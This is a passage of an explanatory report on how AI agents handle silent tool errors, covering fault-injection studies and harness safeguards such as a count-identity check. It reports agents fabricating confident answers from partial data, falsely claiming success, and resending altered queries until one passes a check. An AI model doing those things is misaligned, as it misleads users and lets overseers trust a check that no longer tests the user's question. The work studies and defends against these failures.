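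Preventing misdirected payments matters because recovery often fails. In 2021, the Payment Systems Regulator noted that a significant number of accidentally misdirected payments were never recovered. No comparable official figure seems to exist yet for misdirected payments under the EU rule.

### How people get around checks

A check that works at first can lose much of its value as people find ways around it. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied barcode scanning at five hospitals through observations, interviews, staff meetings and computer logs, and found 15 types of workaround.

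Some nurses made copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them on doorframes, carts or the scanner. Others wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves. When a dose consisted of several tablets, some scanned one package repeatedly instead of scanning each one, so they could miss a package of a different strength. In each case the computer recorded a successful check, but the scan no longer verified the patient's identity or the tablets being given.

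The workarounds usually had practical causes, of which Koppel and colleagues list 31. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries failed, and some carts did not fit through the door. If the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets for a 40 mg dose, the scanner might accept only a single 40 mg tablet, so a nurse with the correct dose had to override the alert.

In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses recorded 10.3% of medicines without a scan to confirm them, and in 4.2% of cases they did not confirm the patient's identity by scan. Many of these overrides were correct, so the figures are not error rates. They show how often nurses had to treat an alert as a false alarm, and an alert for a real mismatch looks much the same.

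More recent studies suggest that the problem persists. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* uses observations made in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions reports that 62.7% of the almost 6,000 observed doses involved a workaround. In an earlier analysis of these observations, Willem van der Veen and colleagues (2018) found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) reports that nurses on two Norwegian wards deviated from the barcode policy in more than half of observations.

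People also dismiss alerts out of habit. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed research on drug-safety alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of these alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but doctors may learn to dismiss the important ones too. Habit weakens some checks less than others. The identity message that Green and colleagues studied kept most of its effect for two years.

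A required field can also fail when people don't have the information, because they enter something the software will accept. "Babygirl" satisfied the rule that every patient must have a first name, but it did little to identify the patient. In South Africa, staff also register laboratory tests under placeholder names for babies. *Evaluating patient data quality in South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service* found that 21.85% of these records could be linked to another test, compared with 40.78% of records with a given name. Some of the babies may have had no other test to link, but the gap appeared in every age group.

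A model may respond to a required field in the same way. If the refund tool requires an email address and the agent doesn't have one, the agent may invent one, and the log then looks as if somebody checked. A tool that accepts "unknown" and passes the case to a staff member avoids this.

New checks can also replace old ones. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, hospital pharmacists listed not needing a colleague's manual double check as an advantage of scanning. Scanning doesn't check whether the doctor should have prescribed the drug, so dropping the double check makes sense if the colleague wouldn't have caught such errors either, and if the scan catches everything else the colleague would have caught.

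### Warnings and blocks

A warning leaves the decision to the person, while a block stops the action until somebody resolves the problem. In the 2013 trial, the click was a mild warning and re-entry was a block. Payee matching is also a warning. Most barcode systems fall in between, since a nurse can override the alert but has to give a reason.

In a trial with 1,981 clinicians, Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-complete block on ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. The antibiotic can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. Doctors who encountered the block dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

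The case for blocking therefore depends on how often a mismatch is a real error and how much harm a delay does. When errors are rare, a name check will probably flag more correct payments than wrong ones, and blocking would delay every flagged payment. If the check instead compares two unique customer numbers, a mismatch nearly always means something is wrong, so blocking delays far fewer correct payments.

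When a safeguard blocks an action, people also need a legitimate way to proceed. Clinicians who could open only one record borrowed colleagues' logins, and nurses scanned a copy on the doorframe when a patient's wristband was unreadable. A better system would let the nurse print a new wristband at the bedside after confirming the patient's identity. For a refund, the harness could hold the payment while a staff member compares the order with Maria's original message.

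## Experiments on whether agents notice silent errors

Models don't get tired like human checkers do, so they might be better at noticing rare errors. Researchers have tested this by giving agents wrong tool results and recording how the agents respond.

### How fault injection works

These experiments use fault injection, a method engineers have long used to find weaknesses in computer systems. For agents, the experimenter puts a small program, or wrapper, between the model and its tools. Suppose an agent looks up the price of Maria's kettle before refunding her. The wrapper calls the order service, receives the price of £40, changes it to £58 and passes it to the agent. The experimenter knows the right price and can see whether the agent questions the figure, looks it up again or refunds £58.

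In most of these experiments, the wrapper alters a result only once, so an agent can get the correct value by repeating the lookup. This makes the test easier than many real faults, such as a service ignoring a date filter, which would happen again when the agent repeats the lookup.

Agents also take different routes through a task, and some never make the call that the wrapper would have altered. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of online shopping agents by replaying a recorded run up to a chosen point, inserting a wrong value there, and letting each model continue. Every model therefore encountered the same error after the same history.

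### Loud and silent errors in the same tasks

Kraishan compared loud and silent errors in 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. Kraishan tested six models, an ordinary model and a reasoning model from each of three families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it acts.

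The wrapper produced three kinds of loud error: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a rejected parameter name. For the silent error, it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. Other trials had no fault. Kraishan excluded 226 of the 1,920 trials, in which the agent never triggered the planned fault.

A separate model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told which trials contained a fault. It agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 trials that both judged.

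| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |

The rates for the three loud errors were within one percentage point of each other, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result.

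The 58.8% probably overstates how often agents noticed the wrong value, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with a correct result. If agents report unrelated problems equally often whether the value is right or wrong, and notice a share p of the wrong values, then p + (1 − p) × 0.268 = 0.588, so p is about 44%. The same calculation gives 88% for loud errors. The assumption is rough, but the estimate suggests that these agents missed more than half of the silent errors.

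In 450 matched pairs of trials, reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family, but they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered from faults about equally often.

This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. Most of the difference came from Qwen3, and the gap for Claude disappeared in one of the two analyses. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The judge also relied on what agents wrote, so a reasoning model that dealt with a problem without mentioning it would count as not noticing it.

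In a further test, Kraishan told both versions of Claude to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The share of silent errors they treated as a problem barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Other models or instructions might have given a different result.

Silent errors did little damage to the simulated records. Kraishan compared the records at the end of each trial with those from a fault-free run of the same model and task. The two sets of records matched in 60.4% of trials with a silent error, compared with 63.3% when both runs were fault-free. The wrapper changed what the agent read but didn't change the records themselves, so the wrong value often affected only what the agent told the user. In Maria's case, the agent might refund the right order but tell her the wrong amount.

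The results may not hold in real use. The environments were simulated, the models were not the strongest available, and 27% of trials ended because the agent reached the limit of 15 tool calls. The confidence interval for silent errors is also wide because the trials reuse the same 24 tasks.

### From noticing to a correct answer

To fix a silent error, an agent has to suspect the value, find better evidence and then use it. Zhang and colleagues measured these steps separately in 10 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They chose 167 points in real e-commerce workflows and prepared three versions of each, one with a correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with a visible failure. An agent counted as noticing only if it identified the problem and acted on it.

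| Version | Agents noticed the problem | Agents completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | – | 72–83% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% |
| Visible failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the models. Silent errors cut the success rate by roughly half or more, even though calling the original tool again would have returned the correct value. GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models, called that tool again in only 7% of runs.

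Agents noticed 34% of wrong numbers, but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. Such a category looks odd only to a reader who remembers the context, for example that the customer watches only local sports. Zhang and colleagues did not test outdated values, because the agent would have had no evidence that they were outdated.

They also tried a stronger version of Kraishan's instruction, in which the model had to take an extra step to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three models in this test noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but task success rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. Making the check a separate step may work better than adding a line to the prompt, but it doesn't ensure that the agent acts on the errors it notices.

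In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) examined what happens after an agent checks. Their agents answered questions about small data tables. A wrapper altered the result of a calculation or search but left the table intact, so the right answer was always available in principle. For example, an agent asked for the store with the highest revenue might receive the right amount with the wrong store's name. In 118 tasks with a GPT model, success fell from 92–99% to 59–67%, depending on the software framework around the model.

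They then tested several ways of checking with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same tasks.

| Procedure | Correct answers when the wrapper altered a result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| A second attempt from scratch | 100% |
| A second attempt, with instructions to verify the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist for both attempts | 97% |

An ordinary second attempt did at least as well as explicit verification, probably because the wrapper altered only the first suitable result, so a fresh attempt usually received correct data. The ranking of the three two-attempt procedures is uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong. When people graded a sample of 20 tasks, the score for verification without a checklist rose from 80% to 100%.

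A smaller experiment shows that the success of a second attempt depends heavily on the evidence it receives. Tao and Yin gave an agent corrupted evidence in 24 tasks, then let it either start again or review its work, twice for each task. When the new evidence was correct, the agent succeeded in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews. When the new evidence was corrupted too, it failed every time.

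In another 1,572 runs, later results could also be wrong. The automatic grader found 101 runs in which the agent checked and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check returned corrupted evidence, so the agent never received a correction. To catch the error, even a suspicious agent needs at least one source that the fault doesn't affect.

Agents that get good evidence later can recover from an error without mentioning it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes 3,175 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers took successful runs, replaced one important tool result with a wrong one, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. In 54.8%, it did so without saying that the earlier evidence was wrong.

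An agent may recover in this way because a later article contradicts the wrong one, or because the model knows the answer from its training. Neither would help much with Maria's order, since the model has never seen it and may look it up only once. Silent recovery also leaves the user unaware that a tool is faulty. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of runs, depending on the conditions, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78%. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually missed wrong evidence that read well.

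### Partial data and invented answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* measures how often agents that can't complete a task say so and how often they make something up. Four models worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. The share of runs ending in a confident wrong answer ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4, but gave confident wrong answers in 19.0% of runs.

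The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, and in 15.3% when the system denied permission to read the data. In 78.1% of the runs where permission was denied, the agent reported the failure or gave no result. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

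To test whether the reply's content caused the difference, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it clearly stated that the data was unavailable.

Repeated failed attempts were rarely the reason agents fabricated values. After receiving partial or damaged data, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. They usually accepted the data immediately and calculated from it. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help with partial data, where an agent that doesn't know rows are missing has no reason to think it is inventing anything. The fabrication rate there went from 38% to 40%.

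When the researchers stopped the models from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed less. But the fabrication study compared each model with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan's clearest gap was between two separately trained Qwen3 models. Kraishan also compared a single Claude model with reasoning on and off, but that gap was less certain. The studies also measured different outcomes, and an agent can avoid giving a false answer without saying that a result looked wrong. Together, the studies suggest that a short written reasoning step helps, but not that reasoning models are always more careful.

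### Why the rates differ

The studies give very different impressions of how well agents handle silent errors, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What counts as success | Rate with silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | The agent treats the result as a problem | 59% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent identifies the problem and acts on it | 21–34%, by model |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | The final answer is correct | 87.5% |

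An agent that writes "this price looks high" and then refunds it anyway could count as noticing under Kraishan's definition, but not under Zhang and colleagues' definition. An agent that finds the right answer without comment counts as a success only in the third row.

Whether an agent notices an error also depends on how obvious the error is. A negative stock count contradicts common sense, but a wrong price of £58 for a kettle looks normal. Even when an error is obvious, agents don't always respond well. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools. Many of its silent errors are blatant, such as results that break the laws of physics or contradict themselves. An agent counted as recovering if it retried the tool, found another route, or stopped when there was none.

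| Fault | Recovery from loud errors | Recovery from silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Affects one call | 81% | 28% |
| Affects every call to the tool | 38% | 18% |

These figures are averages from tests in which the prompt warned the models about faulty tools. On average, recovery was 37 percentage points lower for silent errors than for explicit ones. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, mainly because agents handled those badly even when the error was explicit. ToolMaze scores what an agent does next, so it can't show how many agents noticed an absurd value and carried on anyway.

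The third reason is that agents can sometimes check a tool's result against other evidence. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that used tools to analyse images they could also see themselves. In 309 cases, the agent already had the right answer before a tool returned a wrong one, and it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (14%). This figure is approximate because another model decided which tool results were wrong. It is still much lower than the losses that Zhang and colleagues found in shopping data, where the agent often had only the tool's output.

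EnvTrustBench's *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale* reports the worst result. Its agents worked with files, logs and command outputs that were outdated, wrong or deliberately misleading. In one task, a false message said that a database had passed its checks and was ready to move. Agents followed the misleading evidence to the wrong outcome in 83.3% of 3,850 runs. The score depends on the files an agent leaves behind, so a warning in its final message would not count. The designers included attacks and built each task around a tempting wrong path, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary faults cause damage.

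The harness made a large difference in these tests. Qwen3.6-Plus took the wrong path in 68.7% of runs with the Codex harness and 90.2% with OpenClaw. A noticing rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and a company can't safely assume its own agent will have the same rate.

### The case for relying on vigilance

The most encouraging early evidence comes from *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which gave five models arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, the size or the sign of the answer. Many models copied the wrong result, even for problems they could solve alone. When the models reasoned step by step, warning them that the tool could be wrong and asking them to verify its output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

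In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. GPT-4 was right in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 and the other larger models also caught most errors in problems they could not solve themselves. After a warning, smaller models became more cautious but also rejected many correct answers.

Agents would probably notice fewer errors during real work than the models did in these tests. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it can't work out a fact such as the price of Maria's kettle. In the second test, half of the answers were wrong, which may have made the models more suspicious. The models also had no other task, and Kraishan suggests that a general warning loses its effect when the agent also has a plan to carry out.

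Warnings can help newer models in longer tasks. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 6.75% of ToolMaze tasks that contained a one-off silent error. With a prompt that described possible faults, it completed 43.25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 5.75% to 27.75%, but the smaller Qwen3.5-35B improved only from 6.25% to 7.50%. The stronger models could evidently detect some bad data that they missed without a warning.

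The prompt told models to check whether values were reasonable, mentioned other ways to complete a step, and allowed them to stop and report a failure. It isn't clear which part helped. Gemini also stayed well below the 71% it achieved when nothing was wrong.

Training is another way to improve vigilance. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained models on more than 50,000 examples of agents recovering from tool failures. When a failure occurred, their system also looked up the most similar of about 55 known failures and supplied the recommended response. One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, recovered from 23.75% of failures before training and 89.68% with the full system. Its rate of falsely claiming success after a failure fell from 71% to 17%.

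Without the lookup, the trained Gemma model recovered from 61.4% of failures. That is still a large improvement, but most of the failures produced a clear signal, such as a timeout or an error code. The lookup depends on such a signal, so it would not start when a tool returned £58 instead of £40. The experiment shows that models can learn to respond to signalled errors, but it does not establish how much training would help them notice silent ones. It also relied on GPT-5 to simulate the tools, write the recovery examples and grade the results.

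General progress in models may also help. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the two closed frontier models kept 52% of their normal success rate under silent errors, compared with 39% for the open-weight models. But fault handling may improve more slowly than other skills. Among six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 5 in recovery. Six models from different companies are too few to establish a general law, and size is only one way models improve.

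### Reporting an obstacle to the user

An agent that notices a problem it can't solve still has to report it. A missing file should be an easy case, because the tool returns a plain "not found" error. In the fabrication study, agents found another way to the correct answer in 58.6% of runs with such errors, and in 30.3% they reported the problem or gave no result. In the remaining 11.1%, they presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which can hide the error from the user.

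Newer frontier models may be better at this. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fills in routine gaps from context but asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate and waits before consequential decisions. That is the right behaviour when a refund could be meant for either of two Marias. But this is a developer's description of its own product, and the agent can ask only about gaps it has recognised.

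OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also tells readers to take into account signs that the model knows when it is being tested. Test awareness matters for fault injection because an absurd tool result may reveal the test, and a model that suspects a test might check more carefully than it would in ordinary work.

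None of the fault-injection experiments above included a GPT-6 model, so their rates may be too pessimistic for the best current agents. Suppose an agent like those Kraishan tested handles 1,000 refunds, 20 of which contain a silent error, with no safeguard except its own ability to notice errors. At the rates in that study, it would treat about 12 of the 20 errors as problems, along with 263 of the 980 correct refunds. For some of those 263, the agent would only make a passing remark that delays nobody, but staff could not tell from the remark alone which refunds were wrong.

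Agents already notice obvious errors fairly well, and a warning or training can improve this further. But in the more realistic tests, even recent models miss most errors in which the wrong value is plausible and nothing nearby contradicts it. That miss rate is easier to tolerate when an agent drafts a reply for an employee to read than when it pays out money by itself.

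## Experiments that check what an agent reads

Agents that relied on their own judgement missed many plausible wrong values in trials by Kraishan and others. A harness can instead test each tool result before the agent uses it. Dip and colleagues built a system that does this, SilentGuard, and compared it with several forms of vigilance on the same tasks. Their study seems to be the most direct comparison of the two safeguards so far.

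### Services that ignore part of a question

SilentGuard targets the fault in Maria's order lookup, an ignored filter. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research services and found that ten ignored a misnamed filter. They also found two other silent faults. Six of 14 services returned fewer records than requested, with no error, when the request exceeded their limit. Three dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a badly written date. Eleven of the 15 services had at least one of the three faults.

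Misnamed filters produced some counts that would surprise an expert. ChEMBL, a database of molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. But iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, and both of those numbers look plausible.

Commercial services have the same fault. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched one for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service returned 28,417 people when the range was written as "51,200", but 160,884 when it was written as "51-200", the same number as with no range.

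These tests show how services respond to a mistaken request. They don't show how often agents send one.

### The count identity

SilentGuard detects an ignored filter by sending extra queries and checking whether the records that meet a condition and those that fail it add up to the total.

Suppose the shop has 120 kettle orders and has refunded 9 of them. An agent queries the number of refunded kettle orders. The harness then queries the number of kettle orders not refunded and the total number of kettle orders. A correct service returns 9, 111 and 120, and 9 + 111 = 120. If the service ignores the refund filter, it returns 120 all three times, and the harness detects an error because 120 + 120 does not equal 120.

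One such test can miss a fault in another filter. Suppose the service ignores the product filter instead, and the shop has refunded 60 orders across all products. The three replies are now 60, 940 and 1,000. The first two still add up to the third, although the first should be 9. The harness therefore repeats the test for each filter. For the product filter, it requests the number of refunded orders for other products and the total number of refunded orders. The faulty service returns 60 for both, so the counts for this product and other products add up to 120 instead of the reported total of 60.

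With N for the number of records the service reports, the rule for two conditions A and B is

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

and the same with A and B exchanged. A request with k conditions needs 2k extra queries.

The identity cannot expose a fault that affects all the queries consistently. For example, if a service counts orders for kettle stands as kettle orders and leaves them out of "not kettle", the numbers still add up.

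The identity can also fail when the service is correct. If three kettle orders have no refund status, a database may leave them out of both the refunded and the not-refunded counts, so the sum falls short by three. Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su allowed for this in an earlier method for testing database software by splitting records into true, false and missing. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021), they found 175 bugs, 77 of which were logic errors. SilentGuard splits records only into true and false. Totals that change between queries can also cause false alarms, though the identity held in all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried.

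### Warnings, permission and withholding

The main experiment used 36 questions about an invented catalogue of 400 records, such as how many tumour samples had passed quality control. The service returned only a count, so the agent could not inspect the records. Dip and colleagues built in six kinds of fault, including an ignored filter, "and" treated as "or", and totals capped at five. Each fault affected every call, so repeating a query gave the same wrong number. Seven open-weight models answered each question twice under each fault and twice with no fault.

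The safeguards in the comparison worked as follows:

- **Checklist:** the prompt told the model to look for missing fields, implausible values and contradictions.
- **Reviewer:** a second instance of the model checked each call before it ran.
- **Warning:** the harness ran the count identity and told the agent if a result failed.
- **Warning and permission:** the prompt also said that tools can return wrong data and allowed the answer "cannot be determined".
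- **Withholding (SilentGuard):** the harness repeated a failed query once. If the result failed again, it removed the count and told the agent to query differently or say that the count could not be determined. It rejected any answer containing an unverified count, and after two rejections it gave the answer "cannot be determined" itself.

| Safeguard | Wrong answers under faults | Correct answers under faults | Correct answers with no fault |
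|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Checklist | 72.3% | 16.2% | 84.1% |
| Reviewer | 73.8% | 15.8% | 80.4% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| Withholding | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

In the remaining runs, the agent gave no count.

The checklist and the reviewer made almost no difference, because nothing in the replies looked wrong. The warning supplied the missing evidence, but most models still reported the count. Some stopped doing so when they were also given permission to abstain. With both the warning and permission, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% for the best model to 59% for the worst. Permission without the warning left 73.3% of answers wrong. Under withholding, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers.

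The drop from 70.1% to 1.7% overstates what enforcement adds, because SilentGuard's message also tells the agent it may abstain. The drop from 18.2% to 1.7% is a fairer measure. Permission to abstain accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over a plain warning, and enforcement mainly helps with models that don't abstain even when they are warned and allowed to.

The test also favours SilentGuard because Dip and colleagues designed the faults themselves and excluded from the main experiment two kinds that they knew the count identity could not detect.

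### Evidence without enforcement, and the reverse

In another experiment, Dip and colleagues had the language model gpt-oss-120b judge whether each result was trustworthy. They varied whether this judge saw the replies to the harness's extra queries, and whether its verdict was only advice to the agent or made the harness block the result.

| Wrong answers under faults | Verdict is advice | Harness blocks suspect results |
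|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the extra replies | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge sees the extra replies | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The extra replies and blocking on the judge's verdict helped only in combination. Blocking achieved little without the extra replies because the judge could not distinguish a wrong count from a right one. When the judge had the replies but its verdict was only advisory, it flagged most of the faulty runs, but the agents usually ignored it.

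The 6.1% shows that a model can detect the faults if the harness enforces its verdict. There is little reason to use a model for this task, since checking whether three numbers add up is simple arithmetic. The judge also called results suspect in 13.9% of fault-free runs. As an adviser, it raised the average time for a faulty run to 47 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for SilentGuard.

### Results for three frontier models

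Dip and colleagues later tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The first three columns show wrong answers under faults, and the last shows the average share of correct answers when there were no faults.

| Safeguard | Sol | Terra | Luna | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Model runs the check itself | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
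| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 71.8% |
| Warning and permission | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| Withholding | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 98.1% |

Sol gave the most wrong answers without a safeguard, but a warning stopped nearly all of them. This is the study's best support for relying on model vigilance, and it suggests that some newer models act on evidence that others ignore. Terra and Luna belong to the same generation as Sol but responded much less well to the warning.

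Vigilance also made these models give far fewer correct answers, both when they ran the check themselves and when they were only warned. The warning alone reduced Sol's correct answers on fault-free tasks from 98.6% to 77.8%. It is unclear why, because the count identity raised no false alarms on these tasks when the harness ran it without a model.

These results are harder to check than the others because the models ran on an internal platform at the biotechnology company Genentech, which does not allow the logs to be released, and because the researchers did not write down predictions beforehand. All three models are older than OpenAI's GPT-6 generation.

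### What withholding costs

SilentGuard achieved its low error rate almost entirely by abstaining. Under faults, the open-weight models gave no count in 95.8% of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. In most of these runs the service could not supply the right number, so abstaining was the best available response. But one of the six faults affected only queries containing "not", so the original count was usually right and only the harness's own test queries were spoiled. This fault probably accounts for most of the lost correct answers.

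SilentGuard's overall effect depends on how often faults occur. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, 100 tasks would produce about 68 correct and 22 wrong answers without a safeguard, and about 64 correct and 2 wrong answers with SilentGuard. A user would lose four correct answers and avoid 20 wrong ones. If faults were rarer, the user would lose fewer correct answers and avoid fewer wrong ones.

The tradeoff was worse for faults the researchers had not planned for. After finishing SilentGuard, they wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness without a model on 216 counting tasks. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. In every remaining wrong answer, the numbers added up. For example, the identity never detected a service that matched word stems instead of exact words.

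Lists of records were harder still. On new kinds of fault, SilentGuard reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7% to 7.1%. At those rates, withholding lists is worthwhile only if a wrong list does at least about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. For the new counting faults, the break-even point is about half. The harm from refunding the wrong customer may well exceed both thresholds, but the harm from an error in a rough estimate for an internal report may not.

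SilentGuard needs no extra model calls, but its queries and the agent's additional turns take time. The average faulty run took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as much text. Stopping at the first failed test would catch the same faults with 2.3 extra queries per faulty result instead of 5.2. Coding tasks show a similar tradeoff. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions and reminders brought modest gains on average, while checks that an agent had to pass before finishing could bring larger gains but cost much more.

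For brief faults, repeating every call can work better than SilentGuard. In ToolMaze, when a fault affected only the first call, agents completed 60.4% of tasks if the harness sent every call twice, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. But the harness also repeated bookings, payments and messages, about 2.4 times per run. Repeating calls doesn't help with persistent faults, such as ignored filters.

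### Automatic repair and repeated queries

Since abstaining gives the user no number, Dip and colleagues also tried automatic repair. When a count failed, the harness recalculated it by another route and released the new number if that route passed its own check. On the faults it was designed for, repair produced 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones.

On the 216 tasks with new faults, it produced more correct answers than SilentGuard (79 versus 41) but also more wrong ones (102 versus 53). The harness marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. When the fault was that part of the database did not respond in time, repair raised the number of wrong counts from 20 to 34 out of 36, and a user can't distinguish these from correct counts.

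Agents can also defeat a check unintentionally. One version of the harness accepted only verified counts but left the rejected count visible. With this version, the open-weight models gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time on average (range 0.5% to 24.8%), and the three frontier models averaged 33.9%. In about half of the open-weight models' wrong answers, the agent had kept sending different queries until one passed, then reported that count. The count was correct for the query, but the query no longer matched the user's question.

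Hiding the rejected count made this much rarer, with 13 cases instead of 130. SilentGuard also refuses a count from a query with fewer conditions than another query in the same run. The nurses who scanned spare copies of wristband barcodes got around their check in much the same way.

### Checking the request instead of the result

A simpler safeguard exists for misnamed filters. Many services publish the parameters they accept, so the harness can reject any request that uses a different one. This exposes an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, before the service responds.

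Dip and colleagues tested this on nine real services with documentation that gave one filter name slightly wrong. The seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs without a safeguard, 21.3% with SilentGuard, and 21.0% with only the parameter check. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to about 70% with either safeguard, so the count identity did not contribute to the improvement. Here the agents mostly recovered instead of abstaining, because the rejection often showed them the correct name.

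Checking parameter names against a list can't catch a valid name with a bad value. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. SilentGuard cut wrong answers to 20.0% by changing the date and seeing whether the count changed, since an ignored filter gives the same count for any value. But only 2.9% of answers were correct, because the agents rarely worked out the right format.

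Publishing the permitted values as well as the names can prevent some of these errors. Li and colleagues tested a search field whose description gave "executive" as an example but did not list the other accepted departments. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a value that the service did not recognise. When the researchers added the full list in machine-readable form, the models made this error in none of 89 attempts.

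They also sent deliberately altered requests to services from 27 companies. Where a program could check the rule, all 111 faulty requests produced an error. Where the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 failed silently. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway produced nearly all of these errors, but any program that enforces published rules should produce the same result. However, only 15.2% of parameters in a large public collection of service descriptions had a rule that a program could check.

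A full list of accepted values can also prevent a mistake that no later check would find. One car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts. An invariant would still hold, because the service answered the models' request correctly, but the user got the wrong cars.

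Dip and colleagues examined 84 documented operations in 13 public services to see how widely designers could use these checks. All 84 allow the parameter check, and 61 allow an exact check of the result, such as the count identity or a test that each returned record meets the filter. The 61 include all 43 search and list operations but only 5 of the 16 that fetch a record by its number, so an agent looking up order 4417 would often have no exact check on the reply. The study counted none of the five operations that change data as checkable in this way, so a refund needs other safeguards.

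### Learned rules that only warn

Where no exact invariant exists, a program can learn rules from past results. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) collected normal tool results and looked for patterns that always held, such as prices above zero, a status from a fixed set, or a payment equal to the sum of the items. When a new result breaks one of these rules, the agent receives the result with a warning and a list of other tools that could help. The agent may ignore the warning, because a learned rule can be wrong.

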